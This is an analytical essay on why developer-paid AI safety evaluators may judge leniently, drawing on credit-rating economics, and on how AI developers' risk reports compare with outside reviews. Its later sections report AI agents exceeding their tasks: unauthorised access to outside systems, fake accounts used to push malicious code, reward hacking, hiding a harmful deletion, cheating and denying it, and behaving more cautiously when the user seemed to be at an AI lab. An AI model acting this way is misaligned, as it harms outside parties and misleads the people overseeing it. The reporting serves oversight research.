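Reputation can separate careful evaluators from lenient ones only if failures are visible. A lenient verdict doesn't hurt an evaluator's reputation if the system never fails in public, and some harms are hard to see. If a fraudster uses a model to write better emails, for example, the victims may never learn which model it was.

People must also be able to attribute a failure to the evaluator. The strict evaluator in the worked example passes 10% of unsafe developers and the lenient one passes 80%. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that an evaluator is lenient, and then learns that it passed an unsafe developer, the reader should raise that estimate to about 73%. One well-documented failure can therefore badly damage a lenient evaluator's reputation, as this view predicts.

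The figure depends on careful evaluators rarely making the same mistake. If the best available tests are so poor that even a strict evaluator passes 40% of unsafe developers, the same failure raises the chance that the evaluator is lenient only to 40%. AI tests may have this weakness. Fathom reports that speakers at its workshop said typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns. A lenient evaluator could plausibly say that anyone would have missed the problem.

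The threat of exposure deters leniency only if exposure would come soon enough. In the numerical example, if it comes five years after the verdict, the expected loss shrinks to about $1.55 million, barely more than the gain, and if it comes after six years, leniency is profitable. The evaluator must also expect to still be in business. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, raises the question of whether start-ups in this business would survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. Founders who hope to sell their company to a client in two years have less reason to fear a scandal that would come three years after the sale.

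Finally, enough clients must want a credible verdict more than an easy one. Ball expects them to, because developers hope to sell automation to large companies, which care about reputation and are often in regulated industries. A certificate could then matter more to a developer than an ordinary fine would. Insurers are perhaps the most promising audience, since they lose money when a certified system fails. But Fathom concedes that industry demand for independent assurance is not yet strong, and blames this largely on a lack of visibility.

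Legal benefits could raise demand for certificates while weakening the effect of reputation. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits needs a certificate from a licensed body, but may not care whether customers trust that certificate. Clark and Hadfield describe how this happened with credit ratings. Once governments required certain investors to hold highly rated bonds, issuers needed the rating whether or not it was accurate. They were paying for what the law professor Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license".

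### Licences and the threat to revoke them

Supporters of these proposals answer that licensing can make up for the weaknesses of reputation, because government audits can expose leniency before anything goes wrong and revocation can take away all of an evaluator's income instead of half. In the numerical example, if audits catch one lenient verdict in five and revocation always follows, an evaluator can expect to lose $10 million from a lenient verdict that gains it $1.5 million. The threat deters leniency as long as the government revokes the license in more than 15% of the cases it catches.

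Ball's proposal also gives clients a reason to avoid lenient evaluators. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its safe harbour. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body. If B's model causes a major harm and the commission revokes the body's licence, A loses its protection too, although its own model caused no harm. In effect, the proposal deliberately gives each evaluator's clients a shared reputation, so each developer has a reason to care how strictly its evaluator treats the others.

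Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. With only a handful of frontier developers, one private body might certify half of them, and a commission would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield drew a similar lesson from credit ratings. So many rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe. They recommend paying close attention to whether the government can act on its threats, and limiting evaluators' market shares if necessary.

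California's law has the opposite weakness. The agency may remove an IVO on grounds including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. But developers get no safe harbour, so they lose little if their IVO is removed. An IVO's annual report must summarise its methods and disclose changes in its funding, but it need not list the IVO's verdicts or reveal how the systems it assessed later behaved. The report will therefore do little to help customers compile an IVO's track record. A companion law may have more force, since from 2029 it bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the AI audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

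Clark and Hadfield cite a medical device programme as a more encouraging precedent. A manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. The programme's staff observe auditors at work. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711, and by the end of that period 14 auditing organisations had full or probationary recognition. An auditor that might win over one government would struggle to win over all five, and it would lose access to a worldwide market if it lost its authorisation. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the audits were good.

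That programme had thousands of potential clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that competing regulators will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Reputation is also weaker in such a market. If the evaluator in the numerical example had four equal clients, each would be worth $12.5 million to it in future profits. It would lose $25 million if it were caught passing an unsafe model, so it would gain by passing one to keep a client unless the chance of being caught was above 50%.

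## The view that leniency follows from who chooses and pays

A third view is that leniency is the normal result when developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Developers want their systems to pass, so the evaluators that pass the most systems win the most work. This can happen without anybody lying or lowering their standards.

### Developers as clients

LawAI objects to the main American IVO proposals because developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. An IVO has a financial reason not to fail a client that could switch to a competitor. In Fathom's model, the IVO is separate from the developer but can still depend on it for income. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the risk is judged by insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong.

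This arrangement is known as issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. A government licence can set minimum standards for evaluators, but they can still compete on leniency above that minimum. The less precisely the government can define acceptable work, the more room they have to do so, and nobody can yet define it very precisely for frontier models.

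Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, expect similar pressure among the organisations that train AI auditors and vouch for their competence. They thought more certificates would follow those that two professional associations had already launched. Programmes that compete for students can gain by being cheaper and faster, which lets weaker auditors qualify. An auditor who intends to be strict might then miss dangers despite holding a credential that suggests competence.

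Faveri and colleagues present this as a risk and offer no data on AI credentials. They also describe a shortage of qualified auditors, which could make audits either stricter or more lenient. An auditor with more clients than it can serve can be strict because it has little to fear from losing one, but a shortage also pushes training bodies to turn out auditors quickly. Their main remedy is for governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. They add that governments could at least require companies to complete assessments, without specifying what an assessment must contain. That would leave companies free to choose how rigorous an assessment to buy, which would favor lenient evaluators.

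### The arithmetic of picking the best verdict

Suppose every evaluator is honest and competent. Each scores a model's safety out of 100, and each score equals the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the true score. If a developer hires one evaluator and publishes whatever score it gives, the published score will equal the true score on average.

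A developer that shops around, and publishes only the highest score, will not be. On average, the higher of two scores is 0.56σ above the truth, the highest of three is 0.85σ above it, and the highest of five is 1.16σ above it. The figure for two is easy to derive. The higher of two errors, a and b, equals their average plus half the gap between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term averages zero. The gap a − b has a standard deviation of σ√2. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second term averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

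The table shows what this does for a model with a true score of 60 when the pass mark is 70.

| Verdicts sought | Average published score | Same, if errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Chance of a pass, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 29% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 40% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 58% |

Each of these evaluators would fail the model about five times in six, but a developer that consults five of them will probably get at least one pass. Investigators who later examined the evaluator that passed the model would find nothing wrong, because it did its work properly and its error happened to be the most favourable of the five.

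Evaluators who use the same public tests tend to make the same mistakes, so the developer has less to gain by choosing among them. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). With five evaluators, it falls from 11.6 points to 8.2 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 5.8 if it is 0.75. This does little to help readers, though, because the shared error remains in every score.

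If developers had to disclose every verdict they sought, readers could average them and the selection bias would disappear. The extra evaluations would also make the estimate more precise. The average of five independent scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 10 for a single score, though it is 7.7 if the scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Disclosing only the number of verdicts sought would also help, because a reader who knew that a score was the best of five could subtract 11.6 points.

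Selection also changes which evaluators stay in business. Suppose one evaluator sincerely scores 5 points too high on average and another 5 points too low. A developer that consults both and picks the higher score will pick the generous evaluator about 76% of the time. If evaluators are paid only when the developer uses their verdict, the generous one earns about three times as much. The strict one may eventually close, or decide that its methods were too harsh.

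### Why complex products invite shopping

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, built a model of the bond market around this kind of selection to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. They point out in a column for the research network CEPR that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so that conflict of interest could not by itself explain a recent change.

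In their model, every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer can look at several forecasts and disclose only the most favourable one before auctioning the asset. When assets are simple, the forecasts are similar, so issuers gain little from a second one. Once assets become complex enough, the forecasts differ, issuers start to shop for ratings, and published ratings become too high even though no agency has changed its behaviour.

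The threshold follows from the arithmetic above. A second verdict raises the published score by 0.56σ on average. If it costs the developer as much as 2 points of score are worth, shopping is worthwhile only when σ is above about 3.5 points. Evaluators of frontier models disagree about methods and about which risks matter most, so σ is probably large, and the incentive to shop is greatest where readers most need an accurate verdict. However, a second evaluation requires the developer to give another group of outsiders access to a closely guarded system, which makes it more burdensome than a second bond rating in at least that respect.

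Shopping also works only on readers who don't account for it. A bidder who knew that the issuer had picked the best of several ratings would discount that rating.

### Trusting readers and the price of a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default, which they do with probability d. An agency privately receives a signal about which kind the investment is, and the signal is right with probability e. The agency, which has already posted its fee, then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Issuers don't pay to publish bad ratings, so the agency earns money only from good ones.

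Some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. Others are sophisticated: they can't see the agency's signal, but they understand its incentives. When an investment defaults, all investors learn whether the agency had lied about its signal, and if it had, they ignore its ratings from then on. An agency that has received a bad signal will therefore issue a good rating anyway if

F > e × d × L

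where F is the fee and L is the future profit that the agency would lose. This is the same comparison that the reputation argument relies on, with the chance of exposure broken down into its parts. If the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default half the time and L is $25 million, lying pays whenever the fee is above $10 million.

Bolton and colleagues extend the reputation argument by explaining where the fee comes from. If an agency gives everyone a good rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it, so only trusting investors make such a rating worth buying. When more investors are trusting, an agency can charge more for an inflated rating, and the fee is more likely to exceed the expected punishment. Ratings should therefore be worst in booms, when more people are trusting and fewer investments fail.

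Trusting investors need not be foolish. Bolton and colleagues suggest that they may be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform, or managers who are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. A procurement officer who needs a safety certificate on file before buying an AI system is in much the same position.

The model also predicts more rating inflation for clients who bring large or repeated business. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, and nearly every client of a specialist evaluator would be a large, repeat client.

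Their most surprising result is that two agencies can be worse than one, even if both tell the truth. Suppose that half of all investments are good and each agency's signal is right 80% of the time. If there is only one agency, an investment with a good rating has an 80% chance of being good. If there are two, the issuer can ask both and publish only the good ratings. When the agencies disagree, investors see a single good rating. Trusting investors still put the chance at 80%, but the true chance is 50% because the two signals cancel out. Sophisticated investors notice that the second rating is missing and put the chance at 50%. The issuer then does best by charging a high price that only trusting investors will pay, so the others don't buy and the second agency's information is wasted.

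This result depends on there being enough trusting investors, because shopping for ratings achieves nothing when every investor is sophisticated. It also has an exception, because two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues find that this case arises only when few investors are trusting, and then mostly when a second rating adds little information. In a two-period version of the model, where the punishment for lying is the loss of actual future business, a single agency is always better.

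The main model takes the accuracy of the agencies' methods as given, so it leaves out better ways of testing, the benefit that Hadfield and Clark most hoped competition would bring. It overstates how well reputation deters lying, though, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether an agency lied. Bolton and colleagues themselves call this assumption "somewhat extreme." If investors could tell only one time in five, the fee at which lying becomes profitable would fall from $10 million to $2 million. The model also doesn't punish an agency that gave a good rating in good faith, so an honestly optimistic evaluator would never lose business.

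If agencies charged their fee in advance, whatever the rating, they would have no reason to inflate it, but issuers could still suppress ratings they didn't like. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer had paid for. Even then, an issuer might consult several agencies informally before hiring one. Brian Clarkson, a former president of Moody's, said that the market does not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". The White House accord lets auditors' findings stay private, so an AI developer that received a harsh assessment could likewise look for a more lenient one without its customers knowing.

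### The most optimistic developer moves first

A developer that assesses its own model doesn't choose among outside evaluators, but a similar selection takes place across developers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each judges separately whether the step would do more good than harm. Even if it would do more harm, it happens as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few could do little harm, and his decision alone was enough to bring them there.

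If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which errors are normally distributed and the true value of the step is one standard deviation below zero. Any one person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, but the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. A developer faces the same odds when it needs a pass for a model 10 points below the mark, because in both cases the most favourable of several errors decides the outcome.

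Suppose five developers separately consider whether they can safely release models with a dangerous new ability. Even if their judgements are right on average and none of them is reckless, the first release will tend to come from the developer that rated the danger lowest, along with a risk report explaining why the danger is low. The developers that held back may have published nothing, so the public reads the most optimistic of the five assessments.

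The argument assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. That isn't true of most model releases, because one developer may have much better safeguards than another. The argument fits better when the harm would follow no matter who acted, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model and nobody can take them back. Bostrom and colleagues also leave out developers' commercial motives, which would bias each developer's errors towards release. The curse would add to that bias.

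One remedy is for each developer to ask what it would believe if it knew that all the others had decided to wait. Careful bidders at auctions similarly bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. In one version of the model, where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. However, a less scrupulous rival would often release before a developer that followed this rule.

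Requiring every evaluator to pass a model would prevent developers from picking the most lenient verdict, but it would also block many safe models. If five evaluators must all pass a model with a true score of 80, and the pass mark is 70, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly fails it.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, notes that they concede history does not clearly support this advice. People who acted without permission have sometimes done a great deal of good. The formula for P is not in doubt, but it applies only to steps that are actually harmful, and it does not show how many AI releases are.

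### Certificates that sell even when nobody believes them

Shopping works by misleading trusting readers, but a certificate that brings legal benefits can sell without misleading anyone. Partnoy (1999) developed this argument in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* to explain why credit rating agencies had grown richer and more important since the mid-1970s while, in his view, their ratings had become less informative. He argued that the agencies had moved from selling information to selling regulatory licences, the legal benefits that a high rating brings.

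Partnoy illustrates the idea with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay for its grades, through the price of meat, only because the grades are accurate. If Upton became careless, shoppers would stop relying on it and it would lose its income. Then the government rules that people may buy only Grade A meat and that only a few approved companies, including Upton, may award the grade. Sellers now need Upton's grade whether or not shoppers believe it. With few competitors, Upton can raise its prices, and it can give Grade A to worse meat as long as it keeps the government's approval. Upton still needs a good reputation, but mainly with one government department.

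The bond market went through something similar. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of recognised rating agencies, and mergers later reduced the original seven agencies to three. One SEC rule limited money market funds to highly rated bonds. In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, Partnoy (2009) told the SEC that many issuers would have no access to the market without a rating.

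Partnoy acknowledges that many studies found a strong correlation between ratings and defaults, but he attributes much of it to agencies downgrading bonds after bad news was already public. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) reach a more qualified conclusion in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, which mathematically models rules that favour highly rated bonds. In their model, such rules always increase the volume of highly rated bonds but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the legal advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops gathering information.

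In the earlier numerical example, a scandal would have driven away half the evaluator's business, and leniency was profitable only when the chance of exposure was below 6%. If most clients come for legal protection, and a scandal would drive away only a tenth of the business, leniency is profitable whenever that chance is below 30%.

The American proposals differ in this respect. Ball's safe harbour would be a very valuable licence, and the FRONTIER Act would oblige the largest developers to retain an IVO whatever anyone thought of its work. The legal benefits in Connecticut and California are weaker, so evaluators depend more on customers' trust, but developers also have less reason to hire one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

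Governments may also find it hard to take such benefits away. After the financial crisis, Congress tried to reform credit ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms failed because regulators thwarted them. In 1999 he had proposed that regulators replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. AI regulators have no such substitute, because no market continuously prices the risk that a particular model will cause harm.

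## How far AI developers' safety claims differ from outside findings

All three views assume that some evaluators judge too favourably. In AI, this is easiest to test for developers assessing themselves, because outsiders have begun to check some of their claims. Most of these checks concern Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders usually agreed with the developer's overall conclusion, but several found the evidence for it much weaker than the developer had suggested.

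### Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. The first claim it reviewed was that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. After reading unredacted drafts, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, with one main disagreement. In March, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a later model, Opus 4.6, but called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak.

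Anthropic's February 2026 risk report fared worse. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. Anthropic based its view of what the model could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One answer was missing, and Anthropic counted it as a no. Even a complete survey of that size is limited evidence, because if 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still say yes (at the 95% confidence level).

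METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do research and development in key fields. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report alone probably did not give readers enough evidence to conclude that.

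The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), written for security specialists, notes that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

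Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

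The reason a risk is low affects whether it will stay low in more capable models. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. Two models could then get the same rating of 0.1% risk for different reasons. The first might have a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being capable enough. The second might have a 0.1% chance of being misaligned but certainly be capable enough. If each model's successor were as likely to be misaligned as its predecessor and certainly capable enough, the first risk would rise to 10% and the second would stay at 0.1%. METR's reading of Anthropic's models is closer to the first case, so its agreement about them should not be taken to cover more capable models.

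Readers learn less from a "low" risk rating when the method behind it might miss a higher risk, for the same reason that they learn little from a lenient evaluator's pass. Even a correct rating can add little to what they already believed.

The public version of the August report was more reassuring about automated research than the private one. Anthropic acknowledged publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how uncertain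 it was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For this work METR had extensive access to private data. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence might help other developers speed up. The public therefore cannot check the reasons for METR's conclusions.

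Anthropic itself corrected the clearest case of an over-optimistic rating. According to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. The new rating was still no higher than "low", but an outsider who had read only the earlier report could not have spotted the gap.

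### Incidents that outsiders helped to uncover

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The undercount was an honest mistake, and it came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

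The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

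Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The test results fit either improved training or the models' awareness of being tested, but only improved training would reassure customers much. A sincerely optimistic developer would tend to credit the training.

The same model may also behave differently for different evaluators. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but even unbiased staff at a developer could in principle get reassuring results that outsiders can't reproduce.

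### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

An OpenAI framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It later released Astra as its first model to reach the threshold.

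AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the twelfth failed because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI concluded that both Astra models could break into a better-defended network without human help, which fits OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

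The test had limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a second outside test, which used challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". Zero Energy mostly bears on OpenAI's second condition, planning and carrying out a whole attack, while Irregular's challenges bear more on the first. Since either condition is enough for the rating, the two tests don't contradict each other.

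Here the self-assessment and the outside test agreed, but this is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is too optimistic. OpenAI had rated its model as dangerous, and a developer biased towards release would be expected to understate the danger. A "Critical" rating also advertises a powerful product, so it isn't purely an admission. Optimism would do the most harm if it led OpenAI to overestimate how well its safeguards keep these abilities from criminals. With the safeguards off, AISI could not test how well they do this.

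OpenAI's description of Astra's conduct is a better test of whether developers are too optimistic. OpenAI praised the model for "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding contrasts this praise with independent tests in which Astra went beyond its assigned tasks. Gooding writes for a security vendor, which benefits when people worry about such attacks. OpenAI was also comparing Astra with an earlier model, and Astra could behave better than that model and still go beyond its tasks.

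### Google, Meta and xAI

Outside checks of specific safety claims by Google, Meta and xAI are much harder to find. The closest is a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers used internally in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it had offered them a "silent exit", meaning they could withdraw without METR announcing it. These terms may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but because of them readers cannot tell whether xAI declined, withdrew or was never invited.

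Anthropic's errors are the best documented partly because Anthropic publishes long risk reports and lets METR read private versions. Outsiders can't find a counting error in a staff survey that a company never publishes. The cases above are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is more optimistic than its competitors. Companies that expect an unflattering review have more reason to refuse one, so the unchecked claims may be worse than the checked ones.

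Access is also improving fastest at Anthropic. In October 2026 it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The gap in what outsiders know about different developers will probably widen before it narrows.

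### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

Outsiders can still run one test on many developers' models. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behavior called reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

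The test has 25 scenarios, and the published rate is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The results for Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
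|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a reader can infer little about a model from its developer. A customer choosing an agent could learn more from this table than from most system cards.

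The table does not show which developers are honest, because the tracker measures how often agents cheat but not how closely that matches what their developers claimed. A developer that warned customers its agent cheats in 60% of runs would be well calibrated if Gray Swan found 62.8%, while one that promised its agent never cheats would be wrong even at 0.8%. To test honesty, Gray Swan would need each developer's own estimate for the same scenarios, made in advance and using the same definition of cheating.

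The definition of cheating makes a large difference. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would cheat. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned. A finding that every model cheats and a finding that the best model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred can both be accurate, and a developer can choose which kind of test to publish.

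### How one developer's release can weaken another's safeguards

Leniency can lower other developers' standards as well as harm their credibility. Some safety frameworks, in which developers promise particular safeguards for particular AI abilities, have allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival does without them.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and still keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar exception in its October 2024 policy, reasoning that it would add little to a danger somebody else had already created. Google said more generally in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of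 the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies revise these documents often, so the older wording may no longer be in force.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot show that risks are under control. Without those commitments, Anthropic would not need an exception for lax rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

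The argument for such exceptions is that strict safeguards achieve little once a lax model is available. If 100 people want help with an attack, a careful developer's safeguards might stop 95 of them, while those on a rival's equally capable model stop only 50. If everyone who can get past the careful developer's safeguards can also get past the rival's, 50 people succeed either way. The careful developer could then loosen its safeguards to stop only 60 people without changing that total, and it would still be stricter than its rival.

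But different people may succeed against different safeguards. If the chances of getting past each developer are independent and everyone tries both, about 52 or 53 people succeed while the careful developer stays strict, and 70 succeed once it relaxes. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out relaxing the safeguards in this second case but allow it in the first. A company needs data on both developers' safeguards to tell which case applies, and the company deciding would profit from looser safeguards.

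The exception also depends on someone judging the rival. A rival that assesses itself too leniently will describe its model as less dangerous, or its safeguards as stronger, than they are. The careful developer must then either believe that report or overrule it, and it has a commercial interest in overruling it. Outside tests could help. In Gray Swan's test of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. Whether those figures are "comparable" is still a matter of opinion.

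Strictness could spread in the same way. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. The exceptions show only that developers wanted the freedom to follow a lax rival, and a company might keep that freedom for years without using it.

### Whether published claims can be compared

Developers' headline ratings cannot be compared because they describe different things. OpenAI's "Critical" refers to what a model could do before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" refers to the chance of catastrophe after accounting for safeguards and the model's own inclinations. The same model could accurately receive both ratings. Google's 2025 framework used "critical capability level" for the point at which a model might pose a serious risk without safeguards, which also differs from OpenAI's definition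 of "Critical".

Anthropic at least grades its claims by likelihood. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists them separately. For example, unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. This lets outsiders dispute one step of the argument at a time, as METR did. But Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in that report, so even its own ratings are hard to compare between reports.

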